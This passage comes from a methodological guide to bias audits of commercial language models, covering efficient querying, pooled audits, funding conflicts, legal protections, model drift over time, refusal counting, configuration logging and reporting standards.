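2. Train two small language models to reproduce those scores to within a set tolerance. Train one to make the AUC gap as large as possible and the other to make it as small as possible. Their gaps, μ_max and μ_min, form an interval.
3. Find the texts on which the two small models disagree most, and send those to the audited model.
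4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new scores until (μ_max − μ_min) / 2 is no larger than the error the auditor will accept. Report the midpoint of the interval.

The two small models represent the most and least biased models that fit the answers so far. The texts they disagree on are therefore likely to narrow the interval most.

Hartmann and colleagues compared BAFA with stratified sampling, which picks texts at random while keeping the groups in proportion. They counted how many queries each method needed to bring its average error below a chosen level.

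| Audited model | Error allowed | BAFA | Stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity classifier | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Toxicity classifier | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, judging occupations from biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, judging occupations from biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The 41-fold saving in the first row is the most favourable result. The researchers had deliberately trained that classifier to be biased, and its design resembled BAFA's small models. The number for stratified sampling is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 1,268 to 7,652. The fivefold saving on GPT-4.1-mini is a better guide to auditing a commercial model, though most of that saving disappears at the looser tolerance.

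Knowing when to stop is a more serious problem. The interval contained the true gap in at least 95% of rounds for the toxicity classifier, but in only 33% to 37% for GPT-4.1-mini, depending on how BAFA chose its queries. The misses averaged about 0.01, which is substantial relative to a true gap of between 0.02 and 0.045. Hartmann and colleagues could count the queries needed because they knew the true gap, but an auditor who doesn't know it has to rely on the interval to decide when to stop.

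BAFA's savings are also worth little when calls are cheap. At the running example's prices, the 1,408 calls saved on GPT-4.1-mini would cost about $1.55, while BAFA requires repeated training on a graphics processor. The running example has no correct labels or numeric scores, so it couldn't use BAFA as published. BAFA makes more sense for a system that allows only a few hundred queries.

### Pooling queries

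Several auditors can share the work. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, consider hospitals or employers that each hold some realistic queries but can't share them because they contain personal data. Each organisation queries the model itself and sends the others only four counts: the number of people in each of two groups and the number in each group who received a positive decision. Adding up the counts gives the difference in rates over everyone:

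gap = (positive decisions in group A / people in group A) − (positive decisions in group B / people in group B)

This recovers exactly what one auditor with all the queries would have found, but that may be the wrong quantity for a bias audit. In the invented example below, the model treats Black and White applicants alike at both employers.

| | Black applicants shortlisted | White applicants shortlisted | Gap |
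|---|---|---|---|
| Employer 1 | 50 of 100 (50%) | 450 of 900 (50%) | 0 |
| Employer 2 | 90 of 900 (10%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 0 |
| Both | 140 of 1,000 (14%) | 460 of 1,000 (46%) | −32 points |

The pooled gap arises because most of the Black applicants applied to the more selective employer. If each organisation instead puts both groups' names on the same résumés, its two groups are the same size, so the false gap disappears.

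Pooling also lets a dishonest participant rig the result. Biswas and colleagues simulated 20 honest auditors and a model with a true gap of −0.23. Adding two auditors who sent invented counts was enough to make the model pass as fair.

Their defence, Auditopus, splits the audit into rounds with a fixed number of queries and compares each participant's new counts with that participant's earlier ones. Honest auditors keep sampling from the same material, so their counts stay fairly steady. If an attacker keeps adjusting false counts to cancel out the honest ones, those counts look erratic and Auditopus gives the attacker less weight. Even when 49% of participants were dishonest, Auditopus never passed a moderately or very unfair model. Models close to the limit were harder to classify.

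The defence assumes that the attackers don't coordinate and that the provider can't recognise audit queries. Steady counts don't prove honesty, so the organisers should still vet participants and rerun some of their queries where privacy rules allow.

### Who pays, and what they may want

Universities and public bodies pay for many independent audits. The University of Pennsylvania's Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative funded the hiring audit by Gaebler and colleagues. The German research ministry, the German Research Foundation and the Flemish government supported Hartmann and colleagues. Philanthropic foundations also make grants to universities and civil-society groups. Young and Matthews paid for their audit through a company they own.

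Anthropic gives new users a small amount of free credit and says academic and research discounts may be available. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered up to $1,000 in credits, more than enough to pay for the basic calls in the running example.

A few hundred dollars in credits is unlikely to lead an auditor to a favourable conclusion, but an auditor who depends on a provider for early access or future grants has a reason to avoid offending it. Credits also tie the audit to an account the provider can identify, so the provider could treat the audit's queries differently from ordinary ones. The pressure is greater when a company hires the auditor directly, because it can choose what the audit covers. Hartmann and colleagues warn that companies may audit only the measures on which they do well.

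Several safeguards are cheap compared with the rest of the budget:

- **Pay for the calls.** At $550, many auditors can decline credits altogether.
- **Keep the right to publish.** The contract can give the funder 30 days to point out factual errors, but no power to block or delay the results after that.
- **Fix the question first.** Registering the groups, tasks and primary test before the calls begin makes it harder for a funder to narrow the audit later.
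- **Check for special treatment.** Rerunning 5% of the calls from an ordinary paid account would cost about $28 in the running example.
- **Disclose every tie.** This includes credits, early access, consulting work and jobs, as well as grants.

Auditors should also disclose the tools they used. Young and Matthews reported that Claude helped draft their cases, analysis code and manuscript, and one of the models they audited was Claude Haiku 4.5. That doesn't invalidate their results, but readers should know about it.

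### Terms of service and legal protection

An auditor who uses an API has to accept the provider's terms. These usually permit ordinary prompts, but they may forbid automated use of the consumer product or attempts to get around safeguards. Major providers also forbid using outputs to develop competing models. A small model trained for BAFA hardly competes with the provider's own models, but the auditor should get the provider's written agreement before training one.

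Providers can suspend accounts that appear to break their rules, and an audit can look like misuse. Prompts about slurs or stereotypes, or thousands of nearly identical requests, may set off automated filters. Telling the provider about the audit reduces this risk but makes it easier for the provider to give the audit special treatment. A reasonable compromise is to announce the audit without revealing the prompts or the account.

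The auditor should also prepare for a suspension. Young and Matthews saved each response as soon as it arrived, so an interrupted run could resume without repeating calls. Sending the prompts in random order also helps, because the responses collected before a suspension will be roughly balanced between the groups.

In the United States, researchers have worried that breaking a website's terms of service could be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to create fictitious job seekers and employers to test hiring websites for discrimination. A federal district court ruled that breaking the sites' terms would not in itself violate the Act. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it doesn't stop a provider from closing an account or suing for breach of contract.

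Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed broader protection in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). They asked AI companies to promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. They also asked for protection against suspension, for example by letting universities vouch for researchers or by creating an independent appeal process. Both protections would be voluntary commitments by companies rather than legal rights.

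Under the European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), companies that sign the safety chapter commit not to retaliate against independent evaluators who meet certain conditions. But that chapter concerns systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons, so an ordinary hiring audit may not qualify.

European data-protection law can restrict an audit because it requires organisations to use no more personal data than they need. In 2026, Hartmann and colleagues still listed it among the reasons that comprehensive audits are often infeasible. Invented résumés largely avoid this problem. An auditor who uses real applications should get legal advice before sending them to a provider, and may have to pay for processing within a particular region. OpenAI charges 10% extra for this on its newer models.

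## Running one audit across providers and over time

Auditors access different providers' models through services that accept different settings and change at different times. A difference between two models' results may therefore come from the services, and a result can go out of date even if the auditor and the employer have changed nothing.

### Why the same prompt is not the same test

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) sent identical prompts to models from five providers but could not use identical settings. Claude Fable 5.1 did not accept a temperature setting. Gemini 3.7 Flash always reasoned before answering, Claude ran at low reasoning effort, and GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4 ran with reasoning off.

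Some services ignore a setting without reporting an error. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, an open-weight model called Beam kept reasoning even though the researchers had requested that reasoning be off. They found this by making test calls and reading the output before the main run.

Reasoning raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's pain ratings by almost 0.4 points and cut its opioid offers by 9 to 13 percentage points, but it lowered Qwen3.6 35B's pain ratings by about 0.4 points. Only one difference between patient groups changed significantly after correction. Mismatched reasoning settings are therefore a clearer threat to comparisons of overall rates than to comparisons of group differences, although changes in group differences are also harder to detect.

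Hosts can also run the same weights at different numeric precision, as with the two copies of Gemma 3 in the pain study. Some gateways switch hosts between calls. Young and Matthews assigned each model on their gateway to one host, turned off automatic switching and required the host to support every setting, so that an unsupported setting caused an error.

The software used to reach a model can also add text to the prompt. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) intercepted the requests that command-line coding tools send. By default, Anthropic's tool added a 17,766-character system prompt about software engineering and descriptions of 30 tools. An auditor who sends résumés through such a tool is testing the model as a coding assistant, so direct API calls are better.

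Safety filters are harder to control because providers run them on their own servers. According to Anthropic's documentation, which Facchini examined, the company redeployed Claude Fable 5 on 1 July 2026 with a new safety filter but the same weights.

### Matched settings or provider defaults

An auditor can either make the settings as similar as possible or leave each provider's defaults in place. The two policies support different claims.

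| | Matched settings | Provider defaults |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor sends | The same temperature, output limit and system prompt, with reasoning off or at its lowest level | The prompt, with every optional setting left alone |
| Claim it supports | Under these conditions, one model has a larger contrast than another | A customer who changes nothing gets this contrast from each service |
| Main weakness | Few customers may use these settings, and some models cannot match them | A difference between models may come from their settings, and defaults can change |

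Settings can only be matched approximately across models. A temperature of 0.7 can produce more variation in one model than in another, and a model set to low reasoning effort still reasons, so it is not equivalent to a model that doesn't. Facchini set the temperature to 0.7 where possible and otherwise kept most defaults, so the different effect sizes in that audit may partly reflect settings.

Neither policy supports a claim about a particular employer's screening tool, because such a claim requires testing with that tool's own prompt and settings. The running example compares five models, so matched settings suit its primary test, and any exceptions should appear beside the results. Repeating the 100,000 calls with provider defaults would cost another $110 to $510 at the prices assumed earlier, depending on how many reasoning tokens the models generate.

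### Interleaving the calls

If an auditor tests one model on Monday and another on Tuesday, a temporary fault on Tuesday can look like a difference between the models. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), for example, cites routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests to a model service.

Facchini ran the calls in blocks of repetitions, not in random order. During one run, GPT-5.6 Sol's preference for founders from elite universities rose from 0.27 standard deviations in the first half to 0.42 in the second. The change was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but a random order would have kept it from being confounded with other effects. In another run, the first fifth of Claude's calls took 48 minutes and the remaining four-fifths took 18, which suggests the service changed partway through.

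For the running example, the auditor could interleave the calls as follows:

1. Make one block for each résumé, containing all 80 names for all five models. Each block has 400 calls, and the 250 blocks make up the full 100,000.
2. Put the blocks in random order and shuffle the calls within each one. Every block is balanced by race for every model, so a fault that lasts an hour affects both groups.
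3. Run 25 blocks a day for ten days, at different hours. Batch jobs still work if each batch contains whole blocks.
4. Repeat one fixed block every day to check for changes during collection. This adds about 4% to the calls.
5. Retry only technical failures, such as timeouts, with the same limit for every call. Retrying refusals until the model answers would hide a difference in refusal rates.
6. If the daily check or the served version changes, analyse the periods before and after the change separately before combining them.

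### Refusals and unreadable answers

Many audits discard refusals before scoring, which can remove the bias they are meant to detect. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small models about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. In one set of questions, they asked how the model would feel about, for example, renting the person a room. In another, they asked what action to take on matters such as housing assistance.

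Only Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer any questions. In the first set, it refused 43 of 60 questions about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. In the second, it refused 58 of 60 about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans. An audit that excluded refusals would have missed this difference.

Putting the refusals back did not help, because the scoring tools mostly treated a polite refusal as unbiased. In the first set, one model judge flagged answers about North Koreans 2.38 times as often as answers about Americans without the refusals, and 2.03 times as often with them. Adding the refusals therefore made the model appear less biased against the group it refused more often. A judge that scores one answer at a time cannot detect a difference in refusal rates, so the auditor has to count refusals for each group and report them separately.

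Counting refusals requires care. The researchers' original search for phrases such as "I can't" missed 20 refusals about North Koreans because the model had used a curly apostrophe. The error would have reduced the refusal ratio in the second set from 1.76 to 1.15. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) tested a similar keyword search against human labels, using a sample chosen to include many refusals. One reviewer agreed that all 168 answers flagged by the search were refusals, and found three more among the other 336. Reviewers should also look for evasive answers that never state a refusal.

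The refusals in the study by Kashif and colleagues came from one older model, but *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found different refusal rates by nationality and religion in models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Its prompts were harmful requests about groups, so a refusal may protect the group, whereas a refusal in a hiring audit leaves the applicant without an assessment.

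Discarding unreadable answers can bias an audit when they are related to the outcome. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, a strict parser failed on 2,400 of 6,912 yes-or-no answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort. All but one of these contained a valid answer with unexpected formatting. The parser succeeded more often on dilemmas about which the model had stronger views, so discarding the failures would have over-represented those dilemmas.

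Facchini had far fewer failures, 251 in 248,400 answers, and recovered all of them with one fixed rule. In the largest set of runs, Claude failed in 0.73% of cases with minority-associated names and 0.27% with majority-associated names. The failures were so rare that excluding them would have changed the measured effect of elite education by at most 0.007 standard deviations.

In the running example, the auditor should record each answer as yes, no, refusal or unreadable, using a parser that does not see the applicant's name. The primary contrast uses only valid answers. A second calculation should count refusals as no, because an applicant the model refuses to assess is not shortlisted. Suppose the model refuses 3% of calls with Black-associated names and 1% of calls with White-associated names, and says yes to half of the rest in both groups. The contrast among valid answers is zero, but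 counting refusals as no gives rates of 48.5% and 49.5%. That gap of one percentage point is the smallest difference that matters in this audit.

### Recording which model answered

A model identifier does not specify everything that affects an answer. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, studied the "system fingerprint", a code that OpenAI attached to API responses to identify the configuration behind them. They sent one prompt repeatedly under six identifiers over two months and collected 69,600 codes. The dated identifier gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 returned 163 different codes, the most common of which appeared in only 8.4% of its responses.

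These data show that a dated identifier can lead to many configurations, but not that the model's behaviour changed 163 times. OpenAI does not publish the exact meaning of the codes, and Ristea and Mavroudis did not test whether the answers changed with them. OpenAI has since deprecated the codes, and its newer API does not return them.

For every call, the auditor should save:

- the identifier requested and the model name returned;
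- the host and, where the host discloses it, the numeric precision;
- the complete request, including every setting;
- the complete response, including its headers, token counts and any fingerprint;
- the time of every attempt.

Token counts can reveal text that the auditor did not send. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, turning on a fixed reasoning budget always added 29 input tokens to an otherwise identical request.

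Even a complete log depends on what the provider reports. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a stronger method called attestation, in which secure hardware signs each response with proof of the configuration that produced it. This would let an auditor confirm that two answers came from the same system, but it requires the provider's cooperation and hardware that few services have set up for this purpose.

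### An audit repeated over 13 months

Facchini tested whether a model's audit results still hold a year later. In each call, a model acted as a venture capitalist, read a short startup pitch, and decided whether to invest and how much, in euros. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university changed. The names signalled two genders and six origins. Three of the universities were elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and three were not (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology).

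Each model judged each of 216 founder profiles 25 times, for 5,400 calls per run. Four models took part on 14 September 2025 and six on 14 September 2026. On 18 and 19 October 2026, six models again took part, each judging six different pitches. Facchini made 248,400 calls in total.

By the second date, Facchini could not repeat the audit in the same way for three of the four original models. Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, Mistral had retired Mistral Large 2411, and the hosting company Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service Facchini had used. Only gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 was still available.

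That model still favoured founders from elite universities, but the effect had fallen from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations of the amount invested. An advantage of 0.30 standard deviations for French names over White American names had disappeared. The prompts were character-for-character identical, so they could not have caused the change.

A joint test of nine contrasts, clustered by the 36 names, showed a change in the overall pattern (p = 0.005), although such tests can produce too many false positives when there are few clusters. The falls in the elite and French effects were also significant when Facchini treated each call as independent, but no single contrast remained significant after correction when the analysis clustered by name (corrected p = 0.585 for the elite effect). There is therefore moderate evidence that the overall pattern changed, but only weak evidence about which contrasts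 changed.

### Successors and five-week repeats

The table shows the elite-university effect, in standard deviations, for the pitch that every model judged. Each original model shares a row with its successor, and GPT-4.1 also has its own row.

| Provider | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, same model | GPT-4.1: 0.47 | GPT-4.1: 0.37 | GPT-4.1: 0.38 |
| OpenAI, successor | GPT-4.1: 0.47 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.34 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.17 |
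| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 0.42 | Gemini 3.7 Flash: 0.41 | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 0.61 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.1: 0.24 | DeepSeek-V4: 0.77 | DeepSeek-V4: 0.84 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2411: 0.23 | Mistral Large 2512: 0.51 | Mistral Large 2512: 0.57 |
| Anthropic | Not tested | Claude Fable 5.1: 0.71 | Claude Fable 5.1: 0.88 |

The effect was positive in all 16 runs. It also remained significant in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch in October, and all three exceptions were for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the overall pattern of the nine contrasts differed between each original model and its successor. For the elite effect alone, only DeepSeek's change remained significant after correction across all the pairs. Facchini could compare only GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same day, so a year's delay may explain part of the difference in the other pairs.

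The preference also took a different form in DeepSeek's successor. The gap in the share of founders funded grew from 7 to 33 percentage points, while the gap in the amount given to funded founders fell from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who measured only the amounts given to funded founders would have concluded that the bias had shrunk.

Mistral's figures show a weakness of measuring effects in standard deviations. The standardised effect more than doubled, from 0.23 to 0.51, but the gap in euros fell from €24,084 to €19,691. The standardised effect grew because the new model's amounts varied much less.

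Over the five weeks to October, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V4 and Mistral Large 2512 showed no significant change after correction. Claude's elite effect rose significantly, from 0.71 to 0.88, although its model identifier stayed the same. GPT-5.6 Sol's effect halved, but the change was not significant when the analysis clustered by name. Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash on 8 October, so the October result is for a different model.

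Claude's effect moved by 0.17 in five weeks, more than GPT-4.1's moved in twelve months, which complicates the comparison over a year. With only one repeat per model, Facchini could not estimate how much results normally vary between runs, so some of the apparent drift may be ordinary variation.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* gives separate evidence that a model's behaviour can change while its identifier stays the same. Between June and August 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6's sensitivity to the order of the answer options roughly halved, while its bias towards one answer word did not change. Anthropic's documentation describes the weights behind that identifier as fixed. The estimate of the fall is rough, and the tests used moral dilemmas rather than questions about groups of people, but the results show that one measure can stay constant while another changes.

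### How much notice providers give

Facchini also examined the public documents of the five providers and Together AI. The stated periods below are for generally available models.

| Company | Minimum notice stated | Notice given for an audited model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1, which will shut down on 14 January 2027 |
| Google | None | About 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
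| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for a redirect | Only the removal date of DeepSeek-V3.1 is documented |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1 will stay until at least 1 September 2027 |

OpenAI and Mistral both gave less notice than their documents promised. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company didn't explain the shorter notice it gave. None of the public contracts guarantees a stable model, though large customers may have private contracts with better terms. One person coded the documents with help from a language model.

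### What the 13-month audit can support

Facchini theorizes that a bias can persist across a whole class of models, but that the evidence for it applies to only one model and goes out of date when the provider changes that model. The retirements and redirects strongly support the point about evidence, because an audit of a retired model cannot describe the model that now handles its calls.

The evidence that any single model changed is weaker. The first wave did not record which model had answered. Billing records support the identification of three of the models, but the only evidence for GPT-4.1 is the saved code. Even if the code identifies the model correctly, the data cannot show whether OpenAI changed the model or only the way it served it.

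Facchini developed the theory after collecting the first two waves, so those data can illustrate it but cannot independently test it. The October runs on new pitches are a better test of persistence because a written plan had fixed the expected direction beforehand.

Elite education is not a protected trait, and an investor may have legitimate reasons to consider it. Facchini chose it partly because the effect was large and common to all the models. The reversal that Gao and colleagues found in hiring suggests that gaps by race may be less persistent. Facchini's estimates by origin rest on three names for each combination of gender and origin, all written by ChatGPT and never checked with people.

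### When to repeat an audit

A fixed annual audit is easy to plan and enforce, and it does not depend on a provider announcing its changes. New York City's hiring law uses a one-year period. But a year was too long for three of Facchini's four models, and an employer could have used an untested successor for months before the next audit.

Facchini recommends repeating an audit whenever the model changes. Deprecation notices and redirects are good triggers because they are public and dated. After a deprecation notice, the auditor should run the old and new models side by side while both are available, to separate the effect of the new model from the effect of time.

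Facchini also suggests treating a changed fingerprint as a trigger. In Ristea and Mavroudis's data, the fingerprint of the model in Facchini's year-long comparison changed constantly, so this is impractical for that model.

Regular checks of behaviour are more useful. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends testing every update on a fixed set of prompts and on a fresh set. It measures drift as the share of prompts for which the outcome changes:

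D = Pr[outcome before the update ≠ outcome after the update]

This number has the same weaknesses as the flip rate, so the auditor should compare it with the instability floor and recalculate the contrast.

More sensitive detectors exist. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses the probabilities a model assigns to possible tokens, and can detect a single step of further training. However, only 23% of the endpoints reachable through one large gateway returned those probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) aims to detect changes at low cost with only ordinary API access. These methods can show that a model has changed, but not whether its treatment of groups has changed, so a detected change should lead to a new bias test.

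Repeating the whole test may be simpler for a yes-or-no audit. In the running example, 20,000 calls to one model cost about $22 at the assumed prices, so an employer could afford to repeat them every month. If the calls were independent and the shortlisting rate were 50%, comparing two such audits could reliably detect a change of about 2.8 percentage points in the contrast but might miss a change of one point.

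Facchini also proposes auditing a class of models, such as all of a provider's successive releases. This can reveal a problem that persists after individual models are retired, such as the elite-university effect. But it cannot show that a new model is unbiased, because the size and form of the effect differed between successive models. A regulator could use class audits to decide which biases to look for, but an employer would still need to test the model it uses.

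The best arrangement combines these approaches:

| Event | Response in the running example |
|---|---|
| A new model, a redirect or a deprecation notice | Full audit of the replacement before the employer uses it |
| A new host, precision, reasoning setting, system prompt or known safety filter | Repeat all 20,000 calls for that model |
| A positive result from a change detector, or a shift in refusals | Repeat the calls, and investigate if the contrast has moved |
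| No known change | Monthly repeat of the calls, and a full audit at least once a year |

### What open-weight models solve

An employer that runs an open-weight model on its own computers decides when the model changes. It can save the weights with a digital fingerprint and let an auditor test the same file years later. DeepSeek-V3.1 has open weights, so it could still be studied after one service withdrew it.

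Saving the weights does not preserve the rest of the configuration, so an auditor should also save the serving software, prompt template, precision and hardware details. When Young and Matthews ran Qwen3 14B on their own workstation, another program was using part of the memory, so the model ran partly on a different kind of processor for 21 of the 50 cases in one condition. This could not create a difference between groups, because all the patient identities within each case ran under the same conditions. However, the researchers noticed the problem only because they had recorded the speed of every response.

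Open weights also provide little protection when another company hosts them. The host can change the model's precision or substitute a smaller version under the same name, and the customer may have no way to tell. Young and Matthews concluded from their results for the two copies of Gemma 3 that "an audit of one configuration does not certify another".

Many employers use closed models or lack the hardware to run the largest open ones. Testing an open-weight model in place of an employer's closed model would make the audit easier to repeat, but the results would describe a different system.

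## Reporting standards and legal disclosure rules

Readers can judge an audit only by what the auditors publish. Most providers publish little about bias, and outside auditors each use their own format. Researchers and public bodies have proposed several reporting standards, and New York City already requires employers to publish some audit results.

### What providers and outsiders publish now

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) examines 186 reports that providers released with new models and 248 sources that appeared later. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from outsiders, 17 came from providers, and another 20 came from providers that tested competitors' models alongside their own. The paper scores the detail on each of seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental impact, from 0 to 3. The last column applies this scale to the running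 example.

| Score | What the report contains | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing on the subject | No mention of bias |
| 1 | A vague mention | "We test for racial bias in hiring" |
| 2 | A result, with little about the method | The contrast for each model |
| 3 | Enough detail to understand the result in context | The contrasts, with the names, résumés, prompts and settings |

The 186 release reports averaged about 0.7 for bias, which is below the score for a vague mention. The average fell from 0.94 for models released in 2022 to 0.87 for 2023, 0.58 for 2024 and 0.57 for the first nine months of 2025. Some of this decline could come from a change in which companies were releasing models, but scores also fell within companies. Meta reported bias tests in detail for its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models, but only mentioned them vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Google's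 and Anthropic's reports followed a similar trend.

The decline may have ended. The average rose to 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025, the highest since early 2023, although that quarter included only 11 models. Anthropic's 2026 system card, which reports scores on the BBQ question set, is more recent than anything in the study.

Providers also differ widely in how well they report bias results. In a sample of 16, Google had the highest average score, at 2.0, followed by Cohere (1.83), Meta (1.5), OpenAI (1.47) and Anthropic (1.22). Mistral averaged 0.27, and AI21 Labs, Stability AI and TII scored zero. Even at Google's average, readers could not fully interpret the results.

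Outside evaluations were much more detailed, averaging 2.64 across all seven subjects, compared with 0.77 for providers' own reports. However, the researchers' selection method exaggerates the gap. They searched for studies of each subject and excluded research papers that weren't peer-reviewed. A provider's general release report scores zero for bias if it omits the subject, but a paper that omits bias would not have turned up in the search. The comparison therefore shows that detailed outside work exists, but doesn't establish that outsiders are usually more thorough. The scores also measure only detail, so a full account of a badly designed test would score 3.

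To find out why providers report so little, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people involved in developing models. One, from a for-profit company, said of bias that "it's something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another said that bias depends too much on context for a general test to exist, and that companies worry more about toxic output because it can damage their reputation. Ten interviews cannot represent the industry, but the explanation about reputation fits the scores. In each of the last eight quarters of the study, providers reported more about sensitive content, such as hate speech, than about bias.

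Published results usually omit some of the settings used to produce them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 102,000 published results from benchmarks, which are fixed tests that produce a score. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, at least one basic setting, such as the temperature or the prompt template, was missing. When a provider and an outsider had both reported results for the same test, the provider had disclosed none of these settings and the outsider had disclosed 16.6% of them.

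Missing settings matter because they can change the result. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites two published scores for one Llama model on the same general-knowledge test, 63.7 and 48.8, which differed because of the software that ran the test. Readers can rarely make such a comparison, because 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in the *Evaluation Cards* data had results from only one party. These figures cover all kinds of tests, but a bias audit looking for a gap of one percentage point could be misled by much smaller unexplained differences.

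### Six proposed standards

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) introduces NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to tests that software can run and score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, built on that draft in *Best Practice* (July 2026). Medical researchers have their own checklist, TRIPOD-LLM, which Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues published in 2025.

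The other three are formats for recording results. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary for each model. *Evaluation Cards*, a separate project despite the similar name, is an online tool that collects results from many sources. Much of its data comes from *Every Eval Ever*, a file format and shared database.

| Standard | Who acts | What it asks for | What it leaves out for a bias audit |
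|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Technical staff at developers, deployers and outside evaluators | A defined objective, suitable benchmarks, and careful running, analysis and reporting | Focuses on what a model can do, not on how it treats groups |
| Network best practice | Outside evaluators | A documented purpose and protocol, and checks on automatic grading | Tests of how a model tends to behave, the design of new tests, and interpretation |
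| TRIPOD-LLM | Authors of medical studies | 19 main items and 50 sub-items, from the title to the discussion | Hiring, lending and other non-medical uses |
| EvalCards | Providers | Languages, benchmarks, measures, prompting, safety tests and outside assessments | Any field for bias, groups or cues |
| Evaluation Cards | Mainly software that gathers existing records | The settings, source and comparability of each score | Decisions that leave no published trace, such as pilots |
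| Every Eval Ever | Anyone with results to share | Source, model, settings and measures, with individual answers optional | Dedicated fields for groups and cues among its main parts |

None of the six was designed for a correspondence experiment. The clearest mismatch is the Network's document, which excludes "propensity evaluations", or tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. A bias audit is such a test. The document also excludes advice on building a test and interpreting the results, the two hardest parts of an audit with invented résumés.

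Some of its advice is still useful. The Network asks evaluators who refine a protocol after seeing early results to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. An auditor who did this would disclose the trial and error that preregistration is meant to limit. The document also recommends checking automatic grading against human judgments on a representative sample. For a bias audit, that sample must be large enough to measure the grader's errors for each group separately.

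NIST AI 800-2, a voluntary guide, appears to still be a draft. NIST released it on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, and the Network was still citing the draft in July. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which opened for comment in November, concerns how much advanced AI adds to what people can do, so it does not fill the gap on bias.

TRIPOD-LLM comes closest to a complete reporting checklist for a study. Fourteen of its main items apply to every study, and the others depend on the study's design and task. An auditor outside medicine could use most of those 14 items but would have to add items for the cue, the response format and the smallest difference that matters.

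The main benefit of a short card is that it makes visible the omissions a reader might miss in a model's published documents. Dhar and colleagues used such documents to fill in a card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open-weight model. The card lists 63 languages and results on 11 benchmarks, but it states no measure for six of the benchmarks, and its sections for safety tests and outside assessments are empty.

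EvalCards also calls for a way to challenge a result. Providers would link to a form, name the team that handles complaints and publish a timetable for its decisions. That would help outside auditors, who may now find that a model treats two groups differently but have no one obliged to respond.

### How widely people use them

By May 2026, the Every Eval Ever database held more than 200,000 results from over a hundred contributions, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. The *Evaluation Cards* tool covered 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, with results from 30 organisations. The EvalCards paper presents only three completed cards, all written by its authors.

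Volunteers wrote programs to convert existing results into the Every Eval Ever format, and many of the people who produced those results may not know that the database exists. These numbers therefore do not mean that thousands of evaluators have adopted a standard. The format deliberately requires very little information and accepts incomplete records, because a strict format would exclude most published results. *Evaluation Cards* also does not require evaluators to fill in every field. It argues that long forms duplicate work and that few people have completed them in the past.

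Because of this flexibility, a record can meet the standard and still be useless for repeating an audit. The median benchmark in *Evaluation Cards* has only 10.7% of its documentation fields filled in. A database of incomplete records can show where reporting is poor, but it can't provide unpublished settings.

In the running example, the auditor could use Every Eval Ever to store the five contrasts in a main file and all 100,000 prompts and answers in a companion file, from which anyone could recalculate the results. But in this format the auditor states whether a lower or a higher value of each measure is better, and the best value for a contrast is zero. If the auditor chose "lower is better", a contrast of −2.4 points would look better than one of −0.2. It would be safer to store the shortlisting rate for each group as a separate measure and state the contrast in the notes.

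### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to employers and employment agencies that use an automated tool to replace or substantially assist their decisions about hiring or promotion. They must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias within the year before they use it, and publish a summary of the results. They must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. These duties fall on the employer or agency, not on the company that makes the model.

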